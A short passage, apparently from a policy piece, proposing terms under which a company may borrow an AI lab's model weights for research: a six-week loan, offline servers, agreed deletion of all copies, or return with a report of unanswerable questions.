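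Some research therefore needs the weights. If the lab can't host that research, the company can borrow the weights for six weeks instead of a year, which cuts the time they are at risk by almost 90%. It can keep them on servers with no internet connection and agree on a date for deleting every copy, including backups. If the company can't meet those conditions, it should return the weights and tell the lab which questions about the model it can no longer answer.
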